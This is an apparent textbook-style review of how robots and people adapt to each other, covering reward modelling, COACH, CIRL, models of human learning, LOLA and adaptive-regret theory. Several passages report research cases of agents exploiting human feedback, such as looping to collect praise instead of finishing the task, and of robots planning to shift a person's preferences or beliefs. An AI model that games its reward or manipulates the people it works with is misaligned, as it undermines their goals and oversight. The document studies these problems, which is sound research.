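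The game view can represent a person who comes to prefer A, and it can show when waiting for that change is not worthwhile. But the example assumes that 10 and 6 are the right payoffs. Nikolaidis and colleagues justify a similar assumption by analogy with security games, in which experts supply the payoffs. If the payoffs leave out the strain that A puts on the person's back, a robot that insists on A teaches the person the wrong choice. A person with a sore back would keep preferring clips of B, and a robot trained on those preferences would choose B. Reward modelling keeps the person's judgement as the standard, whereas the game lets the robot try to change that judgement, which raises further ethical questions.

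Reward modelling also requires no theory of how people learn, which matters because changing one number in that theory reversed which plan was better in the game. It takes less human time too, because the robot can practise for thousands of hours against the fitted model, while a game with a real person requires that person in every round. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labour, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

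### Feedback that depends on the learner

The assumption that feedback is a fixed function of behaviour does not always hold. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing some green cells. For two episodes, the dog either walked straight through the green cells, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third episode, every dog took the same detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of this detour an average of 9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the green cells, −18.3 if it had taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. The first average differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. On average, participants praised the step when it improved on the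 dog's earlier behaviour and criticised it otherwise.

No function of state and action alone can produce both responses. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage function, which compares an action with what the learner usually does:

Advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the state under the learner's current policy. In the carrying game, suppose the person follows the robot's lead, only the current round counts, and the robot can also do nothing, for a reward of 0. Choosing B then has an advantage of 6 for a robot that has always done nothing, but −4 for a robot that always chooses A. For the robot that always chooses A, choosing A has an advantage of 0, so praise for A fades once the robot has learned it.

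Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to adjust the policy directly, without a reward model. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the simpler behaviours but tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward to confirm that behaviour. The single reward was lower than the total TAMER had learned to predict, so its estimate for staying still fell and the robot drove forward.

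Results from one trainer who helped design the algorithm are not much evidence that COACH works better in general. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three types of feedback, including feedback that follows the advantage function. They proposed a variant that provably converges for all three.

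Unlike ordinary reward modelling, COACH allows for a person whose feedback changes in response to changes in the robot. But the person is still guiding the robot towards a fixed goal and takes no part in the task itself.

### Rewards as messages

People may not intend their feedback as a reward to be maximised. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Of these, 36 gave feedback that added up to a positive total for walking a loop through the garden and back to the start. A dog maximising its reward could repeat this loop instead of going into the house.

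The same thing could happen with the table. Suppose a person gives +1 each time the table turns towards the position for way A and −0.5 each time it turns back. These ratings are clear as comments on each move, but a robot that maximises them gains half a point each time it turns the table forwards and back, so it has a reason never to leave the room.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) had 180 people train learning algorithms on a similar task. Some algorithms maximised the feedback as reward, while others used it as evidence of what the teacher wanted them to do. People taught the whole task only to the algorithms that used feedback as evidence. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path but kept collecting praise there instead of entering the house. Simulated teachers that gave rewards only for entering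 the house could teach every algorithm, so the failure came from how people used rewards.

These teachers adjusted their feedback to how well the learner performed, but not to how it learned. In the 2015 experiments, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. Their ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its actual performance, and they gave smaller rewards for correct steps as it improved. In the 2019 experiment, however, people did not reduce their praise for steps along the path when a reward maximiser was exploiting it.

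A robot can avoid the problem by inferring which target behaviour would lead a teacher to give this feedback, which requires a model of the teacher as well as of the task. Ho and colleagues describe teaching as a modified Markov game in which the teacher's actions are the rewards and punishments.

### Raters whose standards move

In reward modelling, the reward changes as the policy improves. Christiano and colleagues collect comparisons throughout training, because a better policy produces behaviour that the early clips did not contain, and they chose learning algorithms that can cope with a changing reward. When they collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The researchers assume that the person's preferences stay the same while the model gets closer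 to them.

Knox and Stone had already questioned that assumption. They thought trainers probably raise their standards as an agent improves, and called the trainer's feedback a "moving target", though they did not test the idea. The dog experiments offer some indirect support, since people praised the same correct step less as the dog improved. The experiments do not show whether people's preferences between two finished performances also change.

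If the person's preferences change, pooling old and new comparisons can mislead the robot. Suppose the person makes 100 comparisons before hearing about the sensor and prefers B in 80 of them. They then make 50 more and prefer A in 45. B wins 85 of the 150 comparisons, so the reward model still ranks B higher, although the person now prefers A nine times out of ten. Discarding the first 100 comparisons would correct the ranking, but it would not show why the person changed their mind or whether the robot's behaviour contributed.

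The game model can include such a cause. Nikolaidis and colleagues represent the person's reward by parameters y that change according to a rule:

P(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ, aᴿₜ)

The rule for how a person changes specifies the probability of their next parameters, given their current ones and the robot's action. A robot with this rule can predict how its next action might change the person, while a robot that regularly refits a reward model can follow a change after it happens.

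### A game in which the person's reward is fixed

A method can use a game without being a method of mutual adaptation. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning a person's reward as a two-player Markov game of the same kind as the assistance games described earlier. Both partners receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where θ is a parameter that represents what the person wants and is known only to the person.

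The person in this game has a reason to teach the robot what they value. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two items of office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

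Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve these games with less computation and without assuming that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the simulated person still taught the robot, which interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

The person in this game responds to the robot, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static. A static θ does not describe someone who pushes for B because they have not heard about the sensor. The robot would take the push as evidence that the person wants B and would probably settle on B, as it did with the reward model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also leave for future work how two independent agents arrive at compatible policies, a central difficulty in the carrying game.

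Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of this framework, in which the person can only state preferences. Reward modelling can therefore also count as a game, but one in which the person's reward never changes. Nikolaidis and colleagues say their model reverses the roles, because the person learns the payoffs from the robot. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person already knows what they want, and in the repeated game, the robot already knows what the task is worth. Neither model would be enough on its own if the person still had to learn about the sensor and the robot still had to learn about the person's back.

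## Do people learn the way the model assumes?

In each of the game models above, the robot's designer supplies a rule for how the person changes. In the carrying game, one imagined person copied the robot's last choice and another had a fixed chance of learning about the sensor. A different rule is to treat the person as a reinforcement learner, who repeats whatever has brought rewards. Experimental economists have tested whether people follow this rule when they play the same game many times.

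### Predicting choices from past payoffs

Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, gathered every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that the players have to randomise. They added one experiment of their own. Their simplest model gives each option j a propensity qⱼ. After each round, the player adds the payoff r, less the smallest payoff in the game, to the propensity of the option they chose:

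qⱼ ← qⱼ + (r − r_min)

P(j) = qⱼ / Σ qₖ

The second line gives the probability of choosing option j next time. Suppose a person starts the carrying game with a propensity of 10 for both A and B, and both partners then choose B for ten rounds. The propensity for B rises to 70, and the person's probability of choosing A falls to 10/80, or 0.125. The robot then switches to A for good. Choosing B now earns the person no reward and leaves both propensities unchanged, so they learn only when they choose A. On average, it takes about 23 rounds, including 17 in which they choose B, before they are as likely to choose A as B.

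Sarin and Vahid (1999), in a paper also called *Predicting How People Play Games*, list the scores for all twelve games. Each score is the average squared gap between the predicted and observed shares of choices, multiplied by 100. A score of 1.00 corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points, and 3.57 to about 19.

| | Five games of one design | Other seven games | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
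| Equilibrium | 7.02 | 1.12 | 3.57 |
| Erev–Roth rule, one parameter | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Erev–Roth rule, three parameters | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Sarin–Vahid rule, one parameter | 0.58 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The one-parameter rule scored 1.02 when Erev and Roth predicted each game from the other eleven, so its overall success does not come from overfitting. But its advantage over equilibrium comes entirely from five games based on a 1960 design by Suppes and Atkinson. Equilibrium predicted people's behavior better in six of the other seven. The three-parameter version, which adds forgetting and random experimentation, did better than equilibrium on average in both groups of games.

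Sarin and Vahid's rule is Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, except that the player always takes the option with the highest estimate. It predicts about as well as the one-parameter Erev–Roth rule, so the averages do not show whether people choose options with probability proportional to past success or always take the one that looks best.

The fitted learning rate also transfers poorly from one game to another. The best single rate for all twelve games was 0.010, but when Sarin and Vahid fitted each game separately, the rates ranged from 0.004 to 0.979 and the average error fell by more than half. A designer who measures how fast people learn one task therefore knows little about how fast they will learn another.

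### Credit for the option not taken

Under the Erev–Roth rule, a person learns nothing about A until they try it. Yet someone who has just pushed for B against a robot pushing for A can see that A would have worked. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, allow for this. Each option has an attraction Xⱼ, and N measures accumulated experience:

N(t) = ρ · N(t − 1) + 1

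Xⱼ(t) = [ φ · N(t − 1) · Xⱼ(t − 1) + wⱼ · uⱼ(t) ] / N(t)

Here uⱼ(t) is what option j earned in round t, or would have earned given what the partner did. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the chosen option and δ for the others, while φ and ρ control how fast old attractions and old experience fade, respectively. A formula like Bradley–Terry's can turn attractions into choice probabilities.

With δ = 0 and ρ = 0, this is a form of reinforcement learning in which only the chosen option is reinforced. With δ = 1 and φ = ρ, it is equivalent to what economists call belief learning, in which a player predicts the partner's next choice from past ones and values each option based on that prediction.

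Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of each of three experimental data sets and predicted the rest. Estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so people gave an unchosen option about half the credit of a chosen one. Estimates of φ were mostly between 0.8 and 1. The full model generally did better than both special cases, although belief learning sometimes outperformed it. Reinforcement learning often fitted the first part of the data better than belief learning but predicted the rest worse, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for a learning rule.

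In the carrying game, the value of δ matters a good deal. Suppose the pair again choose B for ten rounds before the robot insists on A, with both attractions starting at 0, N starting at 1, ρ = 0 and φ = 0.8. With δ = 0.5, A's attraction overtakes B's after four failed rounds, or six if the person thinks A is worth only 4. With δ = 0, A's attraction doesn't grow until the person tries A.

### Partners who stay together

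*Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) reviews where such rules succeed and fail. In ten randomly selected constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a two-parameter learning model predicted a pair's behaviour better than the average of 16 other pairs playing the same game. The equilibrium prediction was only about as accurate as a prediction based on one other pair. The learning model's parameters came from a separate study of individual decisions rather than from these games.

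Simple learning rules predicted people's choices much less well when two people stayed together and had a reason to cooperate. In an experiment by Danieli, people played 300 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 1 if both cooperated and lost 1 if neither did, while a player who defected against a cooperator took 10 from the cooperator. A learner who looks only at past payoffs should cooperate less and less. That happened when players were randomly re-matched after every round, with cooperation at 15% in the last 50 rounds, but it was 65% among players who kept the same partner.

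Erev and Roth attribute such failures to reciprocation and teaching, which simple rules ignore. A person and a robot who work together all day are also a fixed pair. Players have no incentive to defect in the carrying game, but people can still choose actions based on how they expect their partner to respond.

### Fast memory and slow learning

Each rule above has one learning process, but laboratory work on trial-and-error learning suggests that people use at least two. In 2012 the psychologists Anne Collins and Michael Frank published evidence for this from a task described in *Reward learning and working memory*. In this task, people learn which of three responses earns a reward for each stimulus, and the number of stimuli they learn at once varies between blocks.

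A basic reinforcement learner updates each stimulus separately, so adding stimuli should not slow its learning of any one. Working memory, which holds recent events exactly but has little room and fades quickly, should do well with a few stimuli and badly with many. Collins and Frank found that neither process alone could explain what people did. *Modeling choice and reaction time during arbitrary visuomotor learning* also found that a combination worked best, in a task with three stimuli and five actions.

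*Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that, as expected, 92 people's accuracy rose more steeply with each repetition when they had fewer stimuli to learn. The researchers attribute the steeper rise to working memory because earlier modelling and neurophysiological studies support that explanation, though faster reinforcement learning could in principle also produce it.

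A person who carries one kind of table with one robot has little to remember. After seeing A succeed once, they may choose it in the next round, but a robot that plans with the Erev–Roth rule would predict that the change takes many rounds. The robot might treat the switch as chance and return to B, or keep demonstrating something the person already knows. Gradual change becomes a better guess if the pair handle a dozen kinds of furniture, each with its own best way through the door.

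A sudden switch may also not last. If it rests on working memory, the person could return to B after a few days away, because the slow process has had only one success to learn from. A robot that treats the first switch as permanent would then overestimate how much the person has adapted. These are inferences from studies of people pressing buttons, though they fit van Zoelen's observation that pairs change their way of working in jumps.

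### Estimating learning from work with a robot

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, did not choose a learning rule in advance. They estimated one from people's behaviour with a robot arm. In their model, the person has an internal model θ, such as a belief about how the arm moves, and acts almost optimally given that belief:

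P(uₜ | xₜ; θₜ) ∝ exp( Q(xₜ, uₜ; θₜ) )

θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, everything the person has seen and done so far)

Here x is the physical state and u is the person's action. The first line is a noisy version of choosing the best action, and the second is the learning rule. Unlike Erev and Roth's player, who repeats rewarded actions, this person plans with a mistaken model of the robot and corrects it with experience.

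Nobody can observe θ directly, so Tian and colleagues train a neural network to represent f by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. For example, someone who keeps steering straight at a target while the arm drifts left probably doesn't know about the drift, but has probably learned of it once they start aiming to the right. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers assume that the arm's motion is linear and the person's costs are quadratic, which gives a formula for the best action at every θ.

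The robot then treats θ as part of the state and plans how to change it. Its reward penalises errors in the person's internal model and large interventions in the person's control. The arm executes an equal mix of the person's and the robot's commands.

In simulations with known learning rules, the network's estimates of θ became more accurate as it fitted the actions better. In another simulation, which resembles the carrying game, a person tries to put an object in a tray, unaware that only one of three trays has room. A robot that expected the person to learn made more effort early on and needed less later. A robot that assumed people never change made too little effort to persuade the person and ended up just carrying out the person's commands.

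In the study with people, 12 participants first practised without help so that the researchers could fit the network. Another 10 then used a finger in front of a webcam to guide the arm to four goals in a diamond pattern, while software made the arm drift in one direction. Each person did three runs of about a minute with the robot teaching them and three without its help. The drift was different in the two conditions.

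People's commands were significantly closer to optimal with teaching (p = 0.001). The robot had learned to exaggerate the drift at first, which made it easier to notice. Participants did not report better performance or understanding, perhaps because each condition was short.

The result supports planning with a fitted model of learning, but it does not show that the model was accurate. The study had no condition in which the robot disturbed people's commands at random or exaggerated the drift without a model, so the benefit might not depend on the details of f. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the study used one average model for all of them.

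*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses an even rougher model. Its coach for drone racing represents a learner's skill as a number between 0 and 1. After a success, skill may rise, fall or stay the same, and after a failure it may rise or stay the same. The researchers chose the general shape of these probabilities and randomised the details in each training episode, so that the coach would work for many kinds of learner.

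In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of practice in a simulator with this coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. Wang and colleagues say that modelling learners accurately remains an open problem. Their coach also used a new method of sharing control, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the learner model alone. Biswas and colleagues, whose model assumes that people reason about their partner, acknowledge that some people may adapt in other ways.

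### Why might someone keep choosing B?

Suppose the robot keeps choosing A and the person chooses B for five rounds. Under a simple reinforcement rule, the person is learning slowly and will eventually switch if the robot continues with A. But the person may be trying to teach the robot to choose B. Each further round of A could then give them a reason to hold out longer, and both partners would lose rounds waiting for the other to give in.

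People may also start with habits. The one-parameter Erev–Roth rule can't represent someone who has carried tables by way B for years, because it starts with equal propensities. A designer can add a habit to the model, but it is hard to tell apart from slow learning. When Sarin and Vahid tried five other assumptions about people's starting estimates, the best-fitting learning rate varied from 0.007 to 0.120, while the error changed only from 0.91 to 0.71.

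The person may also lack a fact. A colleague could change their choice at once by mentioning the sensor, but a rule whose only input is payoffs cannot represent that conversation. Erev and Roth note that people tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read a description and too little when they learn from experience. A person might therefore avoid B after being told that it occasionally damages the table, but not after using it safely for months.

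Finally, if the designer's payoffs omit something that matters to the person, such as a sore back, a sensible choice looks like a failure to learn. Tian and colleagues similarly warn that if people have a bias that the model leaves out, such as short-sighted planning, the network adjusts its other estimates to compensate, and the robot may then influence people in unintended ways.

### When a rough model is enough

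A robot can choose well without knowing how a person's mind works. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong measure the value of a learning theory by how much more players would have earned if they had followed its recommendations. By this standard, a reinforcement model with one or two parameters is attractive because it needs little data, it fits easily into the robot's planning, and its errors matter only if they change what the robot does.

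In the earlier example, where the person has a probability α of learning about the sensor each time the robot chooses A, an error in the robot's estimate of α matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of a threshold. Over 20 rounds, always choosing A earns more than the 120 from always choosing B if α is above about 0.11. A robot that estimates α at 0.5 when it is really 0.2 still makes the right choice and earns about 151. One that estimates 0.15 when the true value is 0.08 makes the wrong choice and earns about 99, even though its estimate is much closer to the true value.

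The argument is weaker when the robot acts in ways that the data do not cover. Tian and colleagues fitted their network to people practising alone and then used it to plan interventions. This worked in their task, but a planner that searches for the most influential action can easily pick one whose effect the model predicts wrongly. Randomising the simulated learner, as Wang and colleagues did, offers some protection if real people fall within the simulated range.

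Neither approach helps if the person has a reason for refusing that the model leaves out. If the person's back hurts and they never switch, a robot that insists on A for all 20 rounds earns nothing. If it returns to B after three failures, it loses only 18 of the possible 120, whatever the person's reason.

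## What happens when both sides learn at once?

When a single agent keeps improving its own results until nothing changes, it has reached at least a local optimum, where no small adjustment would help. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that there is no similar guarantee when each agent's results depend on choices that other learners are also adjusting. Two partners can both learn sensibly and still settle on a poor outcome or never settle.

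*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that when agents learn at once, each agent's environment changes because the others follow a structured learning process, not because of noise that a simple random process could approximate. Collecting more data over many rounds therefore averages out random slips in a person's choices, but not the person's reactions to the robot, because these depend on what the robot has been doing.

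### Two sensible rules that fail together

Suppose one partner in the carrying game repeats whatever the other chose in the previous round. If the other never changes, they fail to match in at most one round. But if both follow this rule, and the robot starts with A and the person with B, they swap choices every round and always earn 0. Each choice is the best response to the partner's previous choice, but the partner switches at the same time.

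Inertia can break the cycle. Suppose each partner copies the other's last choice with probability s and otherwise repeats their own. After a disagreement, they agree in the next round if exactly one of them switches, which has probability 2s(1 − s). Once they agree, copying keeps them together. With s = 0.5 they disagree for two rounds on average, and with s = 0.9 for between five and six. They are equally likely to end up at A or at B, so inertia doesn't help them find the better way.

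Randomness also breaks the cycle, but it has to decrease over time. If each partner copies in 90% of rounds and tosses a coin in the rest, a disagreement has about a 0.1 chance of ending each round, and so does an agreement. In the long run, the pair agree only half the time and earn an average of 4 per round, less than if they always chose B.

A longer memory works better in this game. In fictitious play, a learning rule from game theory, each player tracks how often the partner has chosen each option and plays the best response to those proportions. After two rounds of disagreement, each has seen the other choose A half the time. That is above the threshold of 0.375, so both choose A in the third round and keep choosing it. They reach agreement because A is worth more than B. If A and B were worth the same, the proportions would produce a tie, and a pair who broke ties badly could keep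 choosing different options.

Finally, the partners can learn at different speeds. If the robot copies after every round and the person reconsiders only after every fifth, the robot moves to B in the second round and the pair stay there. If the robot is the slower one, they settle on A. The pair end up with the slower partner's initial choice, so a robot's learning rate affects which outcome they reach as well as how soon.

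### Competent partners with different conventions

In the carrying game, A and B are incompatible conventions. A robot that has practised with another robot may always choose A and earn 10 a round. A person who has carried tables with the same colleague for years may always choose B and earn 6. Each coordinates perfectly with their usual partner, but together they earn nothing until one of them switches. Their experience makes switching harder, because each has long succeeded with their own choice.

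Giving the robot its half of the best joint plan and trusting the person to play the other half may not avoid this. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) warn in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that this approach can fail when a task has several incompatible solutions. If a task had ten equally good conventions, two partners who each picked one at random would agree one time in ten. The carrying game has only one best plan, so the approach would work if both partners knew the payoffs, but a person who hasn't heard about the sensor doesn't know them. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained only with each other also failed with people in a more complicated task, a cooking game.

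### Remedies that need access to the partner

Researchers who train several artificial agents usually control all of them, so they can use a shared critic, a function that estimates the return from all the agents' actions together. In the carrying game, the critic would learn that A with A is worth 10 and A with B is worth 0. Those values would stay the same as the partner's choices changed, whereas a robot that recorded only its own choices would see the value of A rise and fall. After training, each agent acts without the critic, using only what it can observe.

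A robot could fit a critic to a person's recorded actions, but the training algorithm could not use that critic to adjust the person's policy. The robot would also still have to guess the person's next action. If a simulated partner replaces the person during training, the critic's estimates of future reward depend on that partner's behavior and may be wrong for a real person.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, propose a different remedy, known as LOLA, in which an agent takes account of how its own policy will affect its partner's next learning step. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters θ¹ to increase its return V¹(θ¹, θ²), treating the partner's parameters θ² as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

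V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

where Δθ² is the change the partner is about to make. LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner who takes a step of size η in the direction that most increases their own return.

In the carrying game, where q and p are again the probabilities that the robot and the person choose A, both partners expect a reward of

V = 10pq + 6(1 − p)(1 − q)

An ordinary learner changes q in proportion to 16p − 6, the slope of this function. LOLA adds a second term:

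change in q ∝ (16p − 6) + 16η(16q − 6)

The factor 16q − 6 is what the robot would gain if the person moved towards A. The 16 is how much a rise in q strengthens the person's incentive to move that way.

Suppose p = 0.2 and q = 0.5. The first term is −2.8, so an ordinary learner moves towards B. The second term is 32η. If the person learns in steps of η = 0.1, the total is 0.4 and a LOLA robot moves towards A. If η = 0.05, the total is −1.2 and the robot moves towards B. The robot therefore needs a good estimate of how fast this person learns at this task. Sarin and Vahid's fitted learning rates differed so widely between games that the rate would be hard to guess.

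LOLA does well when its assumptions hold. Foerster and colleagues tested it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

In a harder game, two agents, one red and one blue, collected red and blue coins on a grid. Each agent earned 1 point for any coin it took and lost 2 points whenever the other took a coin of its colour. LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, but about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour. A robot cannot read a person's parameters, so it would have to infer them, probably from much less data.

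The assumption about how the partner learns causes problems even when both learners are machines. *COLA* (2022) shows that LOLA is inconsistent unless its partner is an ordinary learner. When two LOLA agents meet, each tries to shape the other without accounting for being shaped itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) similarly traces LOLA's failures to agents pushing ahead on the assumption that their partners will respond. A robot and a person would be in this position if the robot insisted on A and the person on B, each certain that the other would follow.

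Later methods repair some of these faults. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA addresses the inconsistency, and stable opponent shaping combines LOLA with a more conservative look-ahead rule that has strong convergence guarantees. With both methods, the designer still has to specify how the partner learns.

### Can any algorithm cooperate with every partner?

Loftin and Oliehoek ask whether a robot could do without such assumptions. In their setting, two players repeat the same game for ever. The robot knows the payoffs but not the partner's strategy, and its score is its average payoff in the long run. They compare the robot with a set E of simple alternatives, which they call experts, such as "always choose A". The adaptive regret is

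max V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

where π is the robot's strategy, φ is the partner's, V is the long-run average payoff, and the maximum runs over the experts e in E. It measures how much more the robot would have earned if it had followed the best expert from the beginning.

External regret, a more common measure, is calculated as if the partner would have made the same choices whatever the robot did. It differs from adaptive regret for the pair who copied each other forever. The person chose A half the time, so always choosing A against those recorded choices would have earned 5 a round, and the external regret is 5. But if the robot had always chosen A, the person would have copied it and the pair would have earned 10 a round, so the adaptive regret is 10.

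Some partners make it impossible to avoid adaptive regret. Loftin and Oliehoek give an example in which the robot has two actions and the partner has three:

| | Partner plays b¹ | Partner plays b² | Partner plays b³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot plays a¹** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Robot plays a²** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays b¹ as long as the robot plays a¹, but switches to b³ for good if the robot ever plays a². Another does the reverse, playing b² until the robot plays a¹. Game theorists call these grim-trigger strategies. The robot could earn 2 a round with either partner if it knew which one it had. Because it doesn't know, its first move may limit it to 1 a round from then on. The best it can do is choose between a¹ and a² by coin toss and keep playing that action, for an average of 1.5 a round and a regret of 0.5.

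Few people are so unforgiving, but Loftin and Oliehoek think it reasonable to imagine a partner who falls back on a safe strategy after a bad start. For example, a person whose robot once pushed the wrong way might just hold the table steady from then on.

Several existing algorithms can guarantee no adaptive regret if we consider only "flexible" partners, for whom a trial of some fixed length is enough to judge each expert, whatever happened before the trial. But this condition excludes some ordinary learners, including anyone who uses fictitious play.

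In the example above, suppose the robot has played a¹ for n rounds with a partner who uses fictitious play. The partner does not switch to b² until the robot has played a² for n + 1 rounds. A trial of a² that lasts n/2 rounds therefore earns 0, although a² would earn 2 per round in the long run. In the carrying game, a person who has seen the robot choose B ten times needs to see seven rounds of A before switching, and after a thousand rounds of B they need to see 601. A robot that always gave A a trial of 50 rounds would judge it correctly early on but wrongly later. One algorithm allows the necessary trial to lengthen, but only if it does so more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. With fictitious play, the necessary trial lengthens in proportion to the number of rounds played.

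Loftin and Oliehoek therefore weaken the condition. They call a partner "open-ended" if a robot that commits permanently to an expert will eventually earn that expert's usual average payoff, whatever happened before. Grim-trigger partners fail this test, but partners who use fictitious play pass it in fully cooperative games when the experts are fixed actions.

Even this is not enough for a guarantee. The main theorem covers games with N options for each player, where N is at least 3, and payoffs between 0 and 1. For any N, there is a game and a finite set of experts such that, whatever learning algorithm the robot uses, some open-ended partner gives it an adaptive regret of at least

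½ [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²

Here δ can be any positive number below (N − 2)/N. With δ close to 0, the bound is about 0.06 for three options and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of options grows.

The proof uses a game with a reward of 1 when the players match and 0 otherwise, and it constructs a partner to defeat each kind of algorithm. Against algorithms that eventually settle on one option, the partner chooses at random until the robot has almost certainly settled, then always plays the option the robot was least likely to pick. With ten options, the robot gets about 0.1 a round on average, although it would get 1 by playing the partner's option.

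Other algorithms never stop exploring. Against these, the partner predicts when the robot will probably abandon its current option, chooses at random until then, and would start matching that option just afterwards. If the robot tries each option for 50 rounds, it switches just before the partner would have cooperated. If it tries each option for 100 rounds, the partner waits for 100. Chance may also determine whether an algorithm ever stops exploring, and combining the two constructions produces the bound above.

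The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every adaptive partner, even if every partner forgives early mistakes. A robot could still succeed with a typical person, because the partner in the proof knows the robot's algorithm and plans around it, while most people carrying a table want to get it through the door. For algorithms that might not settle, the partner's strategy may be one that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable, open-ended partner. The bound is zero when there are only two options, so it places no limit on the carrying game.

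Experiments with people are more encouraging. *Cooperating with machines* (2018) reports that a learning algorithm called S# established cooperative relationships with people in five repeated two-player games with perfect information, which the researchers chose to represent different classes of game. This is consistent with the theorem, because a method can work well with the people it meets without working with every mathematically possible partner.

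Loftin and Oliehoek suggest looking for guarantees that assume people adapt for a reason. One possibility is to assume that a person uses the simplest strategy that does as well as possible given their beliefs about the robot. Someone who is sure that the robot will always play a¹ would not use a grim trigger, because always playing b¹ is simpler and earns just as much.

Another possibility is to assume that people reason at levels with a known order. A level-0 player never adapts, a level-1 player adapts to partners who don't, and higher-level players take into account that their partners adapt too. Assuming a highest level would rule out partners whose behaviour isn't a sensible response to any other player. Loftin and Oliehoek did not develop algorithms with guarantees under either assumption, but Biswas and colleagues' two-level training relies on a similar idea.

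### Where a learning pair settles

When a pair do settle, the outcome can depend on whether either partner anticipates the other's response. In a Nash equilibrium, neither does. In a leader–follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium, the leader chooses first, knowing that the follower will play a best response. In the carrying game, any leader who knew the payoffs would choose A, because the follower would then choose A too, but a leader who believed A was worth only 4 would choose B.

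The difference is easier to measure when partners can make small adjustments. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, use a game in which the person chooses a number h and the machine a number m. Each tries to keep a cost low:

Person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

Machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

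For any h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. For any m, the person's cost is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium.

A person who leads can use the fact that the machine will follow. Putting m = h into the person's cost gives

(2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125

This is lowest at h = 0.2, so the pair settle at h = m = 0.2. The person's cost falls from 0.144 to 0.080 while the machine's stays at 0.020.

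At the Nash equilibrium, a person who assumes the machine will stay still has no reason to move toward the better outcome. Moving from −0.2 to 0.2 would raise their cost from 0.144 to 0.224 if m remained at −0.2. The move lowers their cost only because the machine moves too.

Two other outcomes of the game matter for the experiments. If each side correctly anticipates how the other reacts to small changes, and chooses accordingly, the pair can reach a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, called "mutual anticipation" in the table below. If the machine chooses how it reacts in order to steer the person, it can reach its own optimum.

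| | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| **Person leads** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| **Mutual anticipation** | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| **Machine's optimum** | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

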